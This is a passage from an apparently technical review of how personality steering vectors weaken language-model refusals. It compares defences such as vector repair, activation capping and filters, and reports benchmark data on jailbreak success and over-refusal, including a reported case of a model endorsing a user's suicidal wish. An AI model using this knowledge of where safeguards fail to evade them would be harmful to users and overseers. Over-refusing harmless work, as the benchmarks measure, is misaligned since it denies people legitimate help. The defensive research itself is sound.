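### False refusals and the two limits

The repair barely changed the false refusal rate on the 250 harmless XSTest questions. The rate rose by at most 3.2 points above the unsteered baseline and at most 4.2 points above the rate with the original vector. The 4.2-point rise occurred with the self-awareness vector on Llama, where steering had lowered false refusals by 4.4 points, so the repair brought them back to almost the unsteered level.

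Li and Kasneci also removed the limits one at a time, using the corrigibility vector on Llama at α = 1. The table shows changes from the unsteered baseline.

| Version | Attack success (points) | Behaviour score | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Repair with both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
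| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Dropping both limits lowered attack success by another 2.3 points but raised false refusals by 52 points. It also reversed the steered behaviour, because a model that refuses most questions shows little willingness to accept correction. This version was the worst of those compared, even though it would rank first on attack success alone.

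### Removing more than one direction

Refusal may use several directions, so Li and Kasneci tried removing more than one from the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing one learned direction left attack success 6.8 points below the baseline and kept all of the behaviour. Removing two left it 8.7 points below but kept less than half of the behaviour, and removing four or eight was no better than removing one. They suggest that the extra directions overlapped with the behaviour.

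Removing several directions from a single vector can never achieve more than removing one well-chosen direction. Let P be the sum of v's components along any set of perpendicular directions. The rest of v is perpendicular to P, so v's component along P is P itself. Subtracting P in one step therefore gives the same repaired vector as subtracting its parts one by one. The differences in this experiment must come from where each search stopped and from noise in the tests, so they are not evidence of how many directions refusal uses.

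The argument applies to one vector at a time. Removing a single shared direction from all of a service's vectors works only partly. The directions that Li and Kasneci learned for different behaviours had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with each other. They averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the result from a flattery vector that they had left out of training. The original flattery vector raised attack success by 10.6 points. Removing the shared direction reduced that increase to 4.7 points, which recovered a little over half of the lost safety. Removing a direction learned for that vector alone brought attack success to 5.5 points below the baseline.

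### Repairing a personality vector

Nobody has published a test of constrained ablation on Big Five vectors. The nearest evidence comes from three other vectors on Qwen2.5-7B, which steer the model towards flattery, a preference for immediate rewards, and short answers. The short-answer vector raised mean attack success by 8.0 points, although it has no obvious connection with safety. After constrained ablation, attack success was 12.3 points below the baseline and the answers were just as short. The method therefore seems to work even when the behaviour is unrelated to refusal, which is a good sign for traits such as conscientiousness.

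The flattery result is a weak test of whether the repair preserves the vector's intended effect, because the original vector raised the flattery score by only 0.05 on the ten-point scale.

A developer could adapt the method by replacing the behaviour prompts with everyday questions that bring out the trait. The limit on lost effect would then keep the repaired model's answers close to the original steered model's. Refusals may still be out of character, because the safety loss rewards the unsteered model's refusal wording. A repaired pirate model would probably say "I'm sorry, but I can't" instead of refusing like a pirate.

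Each vector needs its own training run. The runs for the ten trait vectors in *PERSONA* would take about 15 hours on one A100, and the developer would have to repeat them whenever the model's weights changed. This is practical for a fixed set of traits, but there are too many blends to train on each one. A service could instead repair each trait vector separately and add the results. However, Li and Kasneci did not test sums of repaired vectors, and combined traits already behave unpredictably on some models.

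Simple repair is a sensible first step because it takes almost no work, but the result still needs the full safety tests. The repair is most likely to be enough when the vector's cosine with the refusal direction is strongly negative. If attack success stays above the baseline, constrained ablation is the better-tested next step, unless the developer can rebuild the vector from examples that already include safe behaviour.

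## Setting the personality in a safer way

Developers can avoid some of the damage when they set the personality. They can choose a different trait or strength, build the steering vector from data that includes refusals, limit how far the activations may move, or set the personality without one. Researchers have tested these choices on open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on behaviours other than Big Five traits, so applying the results to personality steering is usually an inference.

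### Choosing the trait and the strength

Lowering the steering strength helps more than changing the trait on a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, where every steered persona that Li, Yang and colleagues tested weakened safety. At α = 0.25, their steered personas on this model were safer on average than their prompted ones. The personalities were probably weaker too, so a developer should measure trait expression and attack success at each candidate strength and choose one that passes both tests.

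### Putting refusals into the data behind the vector

Compliance steering can make a model less safe even when the data behind the vector contains no harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with one refusal and one helpful reply. On the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, the vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 3.2% to 25.5% on Gemma-7B-it and from 0% to 16% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

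Those figures come from the February 2026 preprint. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Xiong and colleagues add steering with truthfulness and reasoning vectors to the kinds that weaken safety. They also change the claim that steering "systematically erodes" the safety margin to say that it "can erode" it.

Their way of choosing the steering strength, α, may have made the damage worse. On Llama-3-8B, they looked for a value that kept answers to harmless questions good and refusals rare. They report counting refusals on harmful questions, which favours unsafe settings. They settled on about 1.3 and used it for all three models.

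In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues tried a remedy they call STEER-BIND. They paired 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful prompts with refusals, then extracted a vector from the combined set by the same method as before. The table gives results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The attack in the last column, Composition-of-Principles, repeatedly rewrites each request in response to the model's answers.

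| Version | Harmless requests refused | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2 | 4 | 73 |
| Compliance vector | 0 | 36 | 93 |
| STEER-BIND | 1 | 5 | 76 |

STEER-BIND recovered 97% of the lost safety on plain requests and 85% under attack. The second figure is less certain because, in the main experiment, the compliance vector raised attack success on rewritten requests only from 71% to about 81%. Against that smaller loss, an attack success rate of 76% would be a recovery of about half. Xiong and colleagues tested one model and call the study preliminary.

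The results also do not show that STEER-BIND still works. The unsteered model refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests, so a vector with no effect would have scored almost as well. Gemma-7B-it, which refused 18%, would have been a better test. The effect may be weak, because adding the same vector to every prompt's activation cannot directly push harmless prompts toward an answer and harmful ones toward a refusal, although later layers may respond differently to the two. If the harmless examples push the vector away from refusal and the harmful ones push it back, much of the compliance effect may cancel out.

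Cancelling is less of a problem for a personality vector, which doesn't need to affect refusal. A developer could include harmful prompts in the data and have the model refuse them both with and without the trait. Suppose the first number in an activation represents sociability and the second represents refusal. On everyday prompts, outgoing answers average (4, 1) and reserved ones (1, 2), which gives the vector (3, −1). On harmful prompts, outgoing refusals average (4, 5) and reserved refusals (1, 5), which gives (3, 0). Mixing the two sets equally gives (3, −0.5), which keeps the trait at full strength and halves the push against refusal. Nobody has published a test of this on a personality vector.

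### Matching the safe model on harmful prompts

Another way to use safety data is to adjust a finished vector until the steered model processes harmful prompts as the unsteered one does. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start from the original vector v₀ and search for a vector v of the same length that minimises

‖z(harmless, v) − z(harmless, v₀)‖² + λ‖z(harmful, v) − z(harmful, 0)‖²

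Here z is the activation at the prompt's last token, read at a layer after the steered one, and 0 means no steering. The first term preserves the intended behaviour on harmless prompts, the second preserves safety on harmful ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Comparing activations at a later layer lets the method look for a vector whose effects on the two kinds of prompt differ at that layer. The search can change the vector in any way that keeps its length, whereas constrained ablation can only remove one direction from it.

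The search needs 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector toward corrigibility had raised attack success from 28.7% to 45.0%. Aravindan and colleagues report that the optimised vectors kept the intended behaviour and brought attack success below the unsteered level. The size of that gap matters little, because attack success on the same unsteered model was 32.5% in their other experiment, which also used 320 plain HarmBench requests.

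They did not test jailbreaks, and they measured the intended behaviour with multiple-choice questions instead of written answers. They also warn that the method may fail when the wanted and unwanted effects are hard to separate. For example, if a vector makes a model write in another language, matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts may make it refuse in English. A persona's refusals could lose their character in the same way.

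### Passing ordinary tests and failing under attack

A vector built with safety data can pass a test on plain harmful requests and still leave the model easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate three things that steering should leave alone:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, such as refusing plain harmful requests.
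- Robust specificity means that it keeps the related behaviour under attack.

They steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests that sound harmful. They used five steering methods, each in a version meant to protect refusals of truly harmful requests. Four added refusals of harmful requests to the examples of desired behaviour, much as STEER-BIND does. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for false refusals, subtracts its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and removes the remainder from the model's activations.

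The table shows safety scores out of 100 for two of the methods, based on the classifier Llama Guard 2. The jailbreak scores come from 100 harmful requests, each combined with 25 jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Prompts | Unsteered | Mean difference with refusals added | Partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 97 | 93 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | 55 | 27 | 30 |
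| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 88 | 86 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 60 | 44 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain | 95 | 87 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Jailbreak | 92 | 77 | 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Plain | 92 | 96 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jailbreak | 60 | 44 | 50 |

Scores on plain requests mostly did not fall, but every method lowered the jailbreak score on every model, by 5 to 30 points. Results were similar without the added protection, which suggests that the refusals in the data had little effect.

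Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on a two-dimensional plot of the model's activations, in which harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Suppose a model refuses any prompt with a harmfulness score above 2. A plain harmful request scores 3.4 and its jailbreak version scores 2.3, so the model refuses both. If steering lowers every score by 0.5, the model still refuses the plain request, at 2.9, but answers the jailbreak version, at 1.8, so a test using only plain requests would miss the loss.

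The choice of strength probably explains why plain requests stayed safe here and not in the compliance experiment. Goyal and Daumé chose the α that gave the largest value of

(share of harmless requests answered) − (share of harmful requests answered)

This rule penalises harmful answers. It used only plain requests, though, so it could not detect a growing weakness to jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé's results on safety under attack should carry more weight than the STEER-BIND appendix. They cover four models and five methods, and the method closest to STEER-BIND lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score by 28 points. STEER-BIND lowered its model's score by only 3 points, but the unsteered model already answered 73% of the rewritten requests, which left little room to get worse.

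Their vectors reduce refusals by design, so a personality vector might do less damage. But Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering toward other behaviours also did most of its harm when they added jailbreak templates. It is sensible to choose the trait, data and steering strength using results on jailbreaks as well as plain requests, and to reserve some attacks for the final test. Goyal and Daumé caution that tuning against known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones.

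### Limiting how far activations may move

Activation capping sets a minimum for one component of a model's activations so that the model cannot move too far from its usual character. To find this component, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. They averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the mean over all roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The result, the Assistant Axis, points from role-play toward the helpful assistant that developers train.

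At each chosen layer, capping then changes the activation h to

h' = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the floor. If v · h is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise, nothing changes. For example, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, an activation of (4, 3) stays the same, while (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3). The second number never changes because it is the component perpendicular to the axis.

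Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. They got the best balance between safety and ability with a floor at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded across ordinary answers and role-play. They capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the same kind of jailbreak succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the study's three models, so a 60% cut would still leave a rate of 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the best setting using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts.

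They also replayed long conversations in which models had drifted away from the assistant persona without any jailbreak. This tended to happen when users talked about their emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. These are single examples, but they matter for companion chatbots, where emotional conversations are common.

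### Whether capping leaves room for a personality

Capping still leaves developers some room to set a personality, because it limits only one direction. The ordinary assistant sits at the extreme end of the main dimension that separates roles but near the middle of the others, so a developer could move the model along those others without reaching the cap's limit. In one test, a capped Qwen still played an information broker who deals in insider tips, but it refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

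Capping suits some personalities much better than others. On Qwen, the traits and roles least like the assistant include flippant, impulsive and irreverent among the traits, and pirate and comedian among the roles. The floor is close to the average for the model's ordinary answers, so capping would probably make a sarcastic pirate more like the assistant and barely affect a patient tutor. Lu and colleagues did not measure trait expression under capping, so a developer would have to test how much of the character remains.

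Distance from the assistant is also a crude measure of danger. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon made harmful answers much more likely. Across roles, position on the axis correlated moderately with harm (0.39 to 0.52). A cap therefore restricts some harmless characters as much as harmful ones.

The opposite error, failing to cap a harmful activation, may be worse for personality steering. A vector could weaken refusal without lowering the activation along the Assistant Axis, and then capping would do nothing. The Conscientious Cooperator, the most dangerous steered persona on Llama-3.1-8B, has the kind of character that models associate with the assistant. Lu and colleagues set personas with prompts, so their results do not show whether capping would work on this steered persona. A developer can check by measuring v · h with the personality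 switched on. If the model gives harmful answers while v · h is above the floor, the service needs another defence, such as conditional steering.

The floor also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state lay below the floor set for English, with the largest gaps mostly in languages that have little text online. Applying the English floor would therefore alter normal answers in every other language. They did not measure the effect on those answers, but they suggest setting the floor separately for each language.

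### Adding the vector only during fine-tuning

To keep a trait out of a model, developers use preventative steering, which adds a vector for that trait during fine-tuning and removes it before the model is used. If the training data would teach the model to flatter, for instance, the developer adds a flattery vector during training. Because the vector already produces the flattery, training does less to build it into the weights, and the flattery should largely disappear when the developer removes the vector.

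Tang and colleagues audited the method in November 2026 with vectors for hallucination and sycophancy (flattery). They fine-tuned three models on data that brings out each trait and raised the vector's strength in steps from 0 to 3. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, in per cent, at strengths 0 and 3.

| Model | Hallucination vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
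| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 20 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 48 → 48 |

The hallucination vector made all three models much safer on XSTest but was not very effective at reducing hallucination. At full strength, hallucination trait expression was still 94.6% on Llama and at least 70% on the Qwen models. Most of the safety gain came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination had hardly fallen. The two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe prompts at the point where further steering stopped helping.

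The sycophancy vector had small and inconsistent effects. On Llama, attack success rose on HarmBench, while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success showed no net change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement, and compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed on either model, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes in safety.

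Fine-tuning itself seems to have caused much of the safety loss that the hallucination vector prevented. Without steering (strength 0), attack success was 61% to 91% after fine-tuning on the hallucination data and 8% to 48% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues did not measure attack success on the original models, so the share of safety recovered cannot be calculated. Each result also comes from a single run, without adaptive attacks.

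The method is poorly suited to instilling a personality, because adding the vector for the wanted trait during training would tend to keep that trait out of the weights. A more promising use would be to train the personality into the weights while adding a vector for an unwanted side effect, such as compliance with harmful requests. The hallucination results make this worth trying, but Tang and colleagues did not test it.

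### Using examples or training instead of a vector

Setting a personality with harmless sample dialogues in the prompt was safer than steering for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, but not for the Qwen3.5 models. Part of the benefit may come from the examples themselves. When Li, Yang and colleagues gave Llama neutral dialogues with no persona, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time, slightly below the 3.3% baseline.

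Developers can also train the personality into the model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this for 11 personas on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements describing traits such as a willingness to tease the user gently. A larger model answered prompts in that character, and preference training taught the smaller model to favour those answers over its own ordinary ones. The trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which became further training data.

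Prompts designed to break role-play disrupted the trained personas less than those set by system prompt or steering, and training caused little or no loss of general ability. Training also made the three models' preferences among about 150 traits more alike, raising their average rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. A trained character may therefore carry over between models more predictably than a steering vector does.

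Character training can also help a model keep its personality when it refuses a request. When asked where to buy steroids, a sarcastic version of Llama-3.1-8B joked about the user's bodybuilding ambitions and pointed to legal supplements, while a caring version gently suggested healthier approaches.

However, a model can hold on to its character and still comply with harmful requests. One of the 11 personas was deliberately malicious, and a malicious character is worse if it lasts. Maiya and colleagues tested whether the character lasts under pressure, so a developer who uses their method still has to compare harmful compliance before and after training, with and without jailbreaks.

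## Counting false refusals and comparing the defences

A defence can bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so testers also have to count the harmless requests it stops. That count depends heavily on which harmless requests they send.

### What the test sets contain

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as where to buy a can of coke. They fall into ten types, with 25 questions each, including words with two meanings, violence in video games and private details of fictional characters. It also includes 200 harmful questions, most of them made by slightly editing the harmless ones, to catch models that answer everything.

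People labelled each reply as an answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal, where the model objects and then answers anyway. Llama-2-70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%, so counting partial refusals raises its false refusal rate to 59.6%. Averages can also hide that refusals are concentrated on one topic. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 concerned fictional characters.

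Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of test prompts for *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five that should be safe to answer, and three other models voted on which of these were safe. The benchmark contains 600 harmful prompts and 80,000 borderline ones, including a hard subset of roughly 1,000 that at least three leading models refused. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be too. The share could be higher in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so a good model may be right to refuse a few of the prompts in it.

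XSTest results are not always comparable, because studies score them differently. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports the share of the 250 harmless questions refused, which is the usual measure. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines two kinds of error:

score = (250/450) × share of harmless questions refused + (200/450) × share of harmful questions answered

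A model that refuses 36% of the harmless questions and answers none of the harmful ones scores 20%, the same as a model that refuses no harmless questions and answers 45% of the harmful ones.

*IndicGuard* (2026) reports a false refusal rate of 0% on XSTest and compliance with 41.33% of the unsafe prompts. The 0% may come from a faulty test, because the published percentages exactly fit a run that treated 449 of the 450 prompts as harmful and one as harmless. In that case, the false refusal rate was measured on a single prompt.

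### Recent rates for models

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from several of these sets to six commercial models in August 2026. PHTest, FalseReject and EVOREFUSE are newer collections of harmless prompts that look unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused, counting only replies that two judge models both classified as refusals. For Claude Opus 5, the number after the plus sign is the percentage blocked by Anthropic's separate classifier.

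| Model | XSTest | PHTest | EVOREFUSE | OR-Bench, hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 + 1.2 | 1.5 + 3.3 | 2.2 + 10.1 | 6.2 + 17.4 | 15.7 + 13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

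XSTest has become too easy to show differences between these models, but it is still useful for the small open models used in most steering research. The four undefended models that Tran and colleagues tested refused 20% to 42% of XSTest's harmless questions.

A service should log which layer refused each request. Opus 5 and its classifier together stopped 23.6% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and the classifier accounted for about three quarters of those refusals. A developer who saw only the total might retrain the model when the classifier was the main problem.

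General test sets can also miss false refusals in a specialist field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless prompts about biological research and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The test used only 12 such prompts, each run five times, so the exact rates are uncertain. Tests of a persona built to tutor biology students would still need to include harmless biology prompts.

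### Recent rates for guard models

False refusal rates vary between guard models and between tests. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard blocked 1.4% of ordinary instructions and 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless questions.

The results for ShieldGemma seem to conflict. *TRACE* found that the ShieldGemma models flagged harmless content far more often than they missed harmful content, but the smallest ShieldGemma did the opposite in Waibl and colleagues' test. A developer therefore can't choose a guard model based on one published test.

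*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. Its versions blocked on average 6% to 15% of the harmless but borderline prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, 3.7% to 5.1% of ordinary prompts, and 2.3% to 2.8% of ordinary answers. Even 2.3% is far above the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's weapons classifier, probably in part because PGuard covers 29 categories of harm. A developer who wants such wide coverage with fewer false refusals would probably have to raise the thresholds and accept more missed harm.

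### From borderline prompts to ordinary traffic

False refusal rates on borderline sets are high because researchers choose prompts that are easy to misjudge. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals. A borderline rate therefore measures how well a defence handles difficult cases, while measuring how often users meet a refusal requires ordinary traffic.

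A model's refusal rate on ordinary tasks does not predict its refusal rate on XSTest, or the reverse. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. With two of the defences, models refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks, but their refusals on XSTest rose by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

A service can combine the two rates if it knows what share b of its traffic is borderline:

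overall rate = (1 − b) × ordinary rate + b × borderline rate

Suppose a defence blocks 0.1% of ordinary harmless requests and 15% of borderline harmless ones. If 2% of the harmless traffic is borderline, the overall false refusal rate is 0.4%, and borderline requests account for three quarters of the false refusals. A chatbot that plays the villain in murder mysteries might get 20% borderline requests. The same defence would then block 3.1% of the chatbot's harmless traffic.

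### How layers add up

When any layer in a stack can block an answer, each new layer adds false refusals. If the layers make independent errors at rates f₁, f₂ and f₃, the total is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)

If three layers wrongly block 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5% of harmless requests, and do so independently, the total is 0.898%. If the layers tend to block the same harmless requests, the total is lower, but it can't fall below the largest single rate, 0.5%. If they never block the same request, the total is the sum of the rates, 0.9%, so at rates this small independence is close to the worst case.

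These limits hold only if each layer behaves in the stack as it did when tested alone. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stacked seven defences around Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak safety training. The false refusal rate predicted from separate tests was 60%, but the assembled stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts. This is probably because one layer added a system prompt and another scrambled some characters, so the model received different text than in the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had also set the layers with adjustable thresholds to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but that rate did not hold on other sets of harmless prompts.

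A service can instead block an answer only when two layers both flag it. If each layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of harmless answers get blocked. But the service also misses more harmful answers, because two layers that each catch 95% of them would both flag only about 90%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a compromise that uses two thresholds. A probe that takes little compute classifies the clear cases, and a language model classifies those that fall between the thresholds.

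### One million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Without defences, its steered model answers 620 of these, close to the average rate for steered personas on Llama-3.1-8B. The other assumptions are:

- An output filter blocks 0.1% of harmless answers and catches 90% of harmful ones.
- A refusal check stops 0.3% of harmless requests and 80% of the harmful ones that the model would answer.
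- Adversarial training adds false refusals on 0.5% of harmless requests and makes the model refuse half of the harmful ones it used to answer.

With independent errors, the totals are as follows.

| Defences | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless requests blocked per harmful answer stopped, for the added layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 999 | 558 | 1.8 |
| Filter and refusal check | 3,993 | 608 | 60 |
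| All three | 8,968 | 614 | 800 |

Across the whole stack, the service blocks about 15 harmless requests for each harmful answer it stops. The last layer's ratio is much worse, at about 800 to one, because it blocks almost 5,000 more harmless requests to stop six harmful answers. That might be acceptable for stopping instructions that could kill many people, but hardly for stopping help with plagiarism. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, all these ratios would be about ten times as high.

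Layers that miss the same attacks give an even worse return. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful answers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The filter misses 10% of harmful answers and the refusal check misses 20%. With ρ = 0, 2% get past both, or about 12 of the 620. With ρ = 0.5, 8% get past both, or about 50. In that second case, the refusal check stops only 12 harmful answers that the filter would have missed, and it blocks about 240 harmless requests for each one it stops.

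Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this overlap by attacking each of the seven defences separately. Attacks that succeeded against one defence often succeeded against another, but the results agreed no more closely than those from two runs of the same attack on the undefended model. Most of the agreement arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence.

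The main attack searched for effective framing sentences, and under it the undefended model gave harmful answers to 74% of requests. Five of the seven defences made no clear difference, and a sixth reduced the rate only to 65%. The seventh, a guard model, reduced it to 3%. When the attack used another model to rewrite the prompts instead, the guard model let through 19%. These results come from old 7B models with no personality vector, but they are a good reason to test whether each added layer has any effect.

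### What a false refusal costs a persona

When a filter blocks a persona's harmless answer, the user loses both the answer and the persona, because the stock refusal that replaces the answer is out of character. After a false alarm in conditional steering, the user still gets an answer, but without the character's voice. Testers should count the two outcomes separately. If a service reports only refusals, conditional steering will appear to have no side effects even if the persona disappears from 5% of harmless replies.

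Small false refusal rates also add up over a long conversation. At 0.1% per message, about one in ten conversations has at least one false refusal within 100 messages. At the three-layer stack's rate of 0.9%, 59% do. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but a user who keeps returning to the same sensitive subject may get many refusals while most users get none.

One refusal may also lead to another. Jordan selected borderline requests that each model refused only some of the time, and asked some of them right after a different request that the model tended to refuse. Compliance fell by about 6 to 28 percentage points on all five models with enough test items. A service might prevent this by leaving its stock refusals out of the conversation history it sends back to the model, but Jordan did not test that.

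A filter may also wrongly block dark or blunt characters because of their tone. A gangster character might call a user's business plan "dead on arrival" and offer to "bury the competition", and a filter could classify this as a threat. There is no published rate for such errors on steered personas, but a developer can estimate it by running the filter on steered and unsteered answers to the same harmless prompts. If, out of 1,000 pairs, the filter blocks only the gangster's answer in 14 and only the ordinary answer in 2, the gangster's voice raises the block rate by 1.2 percentage points. Human reviewers should check the 14 answers, since steering may have made some of them harmful.

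Retraining the filter on harmless answers in that voice should help. In preliminary tests, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding the kinds of harmless content that an earlier version of their classifier had blocked too often.

### Choosing the baseline

Steering can reduce false refusals, so a defence may seem to cause refusals that it has only restored. On Llama-3.1-8B, Li and Kasneci's corrigibility vector lowered the false refusal rate on XSTest by 5.6 percentage points at α = 1 and raised it by 6.1 points at α = −1.

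After constrained ablation, the false refusal rate at α = 1 was 1.8 points below the unsteered baseline, compared with 5.6 points below it under the original steering. The repair therefore raised the rate by 3.8 points. (Another table in the same paper also lists −1.8 for the original vector, which conflicts with the −5.6.) The unsteered baseline is the better reference because the drop in false refusals may come from the same weakening of refusal that makes steering dangerous. Testers should report the rates without steering, with the original steering and after the repair, so that readers can see both changes.

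### A fair comparison

Published defences differ in their models, attacks, judges and false refusal rates, so their headline figures can't be ranked. A fair test of an output filter, a refusal check, a trained model, a repaired vector and their combinations would work as follows:

1. Use one model, with the same personality vectors. Include the unsteered model and the undefended steered model as references.
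2. Set each defence to the same false refusal rate on the same ordinary traffic. Filters and checks have thresholds to adjust, a repaired vector has its limit on false refusals, and a trained model has its mix of harmless training examples. If one defence can't reach the chosen rate, adjust the others to match it.
3. Attack each complete system with the same number of attempts, and let the attacker adapt to the defence.
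4. Use a judge unrelated to any filter or training data in the test, and have people check a sample.
5. Compare at equal trait expression, and record the share of replies that lose the persona, the delay and the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues followed the second step when they compared probes with larger classifiers. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then compared how many attacks got through each one.

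Results from Tran and colleagues show why counting false refusals matters. On Llama-2-7B, Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions around the user's prompt, cut the success rate of an adaptive attack to 2.0%, almost as low as BarrierSteer's 1.6%. But with Self-Reminder, the model refused 68.0% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 43.4% with BarrierSteer.

Evaluators need repeat runs to measure noise in both the model and the judge. Nguyen and colleagues found considerable noise in the model. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's work, the judge's verdict changed in 4.7% of repeated pairs, even at temperature zero. Differences smaller than this variation are not enough to rank one defence above another.

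### What published results can fill in

No published experiment appears to have run an output classifier on a personality-steered model's answers and reported both the harmful answers it caught and the harmless ones it blocked, so the table combines separate studies. "Measured" means researchers tested the defence on a steered model, and "unsteered" means they tested it without steering. "Inferred" figures come from calculation, and "no data" means there is no figure. All attack success rates are for Llama-3.1-8B.

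| Defence | Attack success | False refusals | Intended trait or behaviour | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier (Qwen3Guard, strict) | 61.8% → 2.6–10.9% (inferred) | 0% to about 15% of harmless answers blocked (unsteered) | Unchanged in answers that pass (inferred) | 0.13 seconds per answer (unsteered) |
| Unsteered copy as refusal check | 42.2% → at most 2.6% (inferred) | At least the unsteered rate (inferred) | Lost in refusals (inferred) | About 0.5 seconds per reply (inferred) |
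| Conditional steering that detects 90% of harmful prompts | 61.8% → 9.2% (inferred) | Unsteered rate on flagged prompts (inferred) | Lost on flagged prompts (inferred) | Almost none (inferred) |
| Model trained with circuit breakers | No data | 4.1 points lower to 6.5 points higher on XSTest (unsteered) | No data | None (inferred) |
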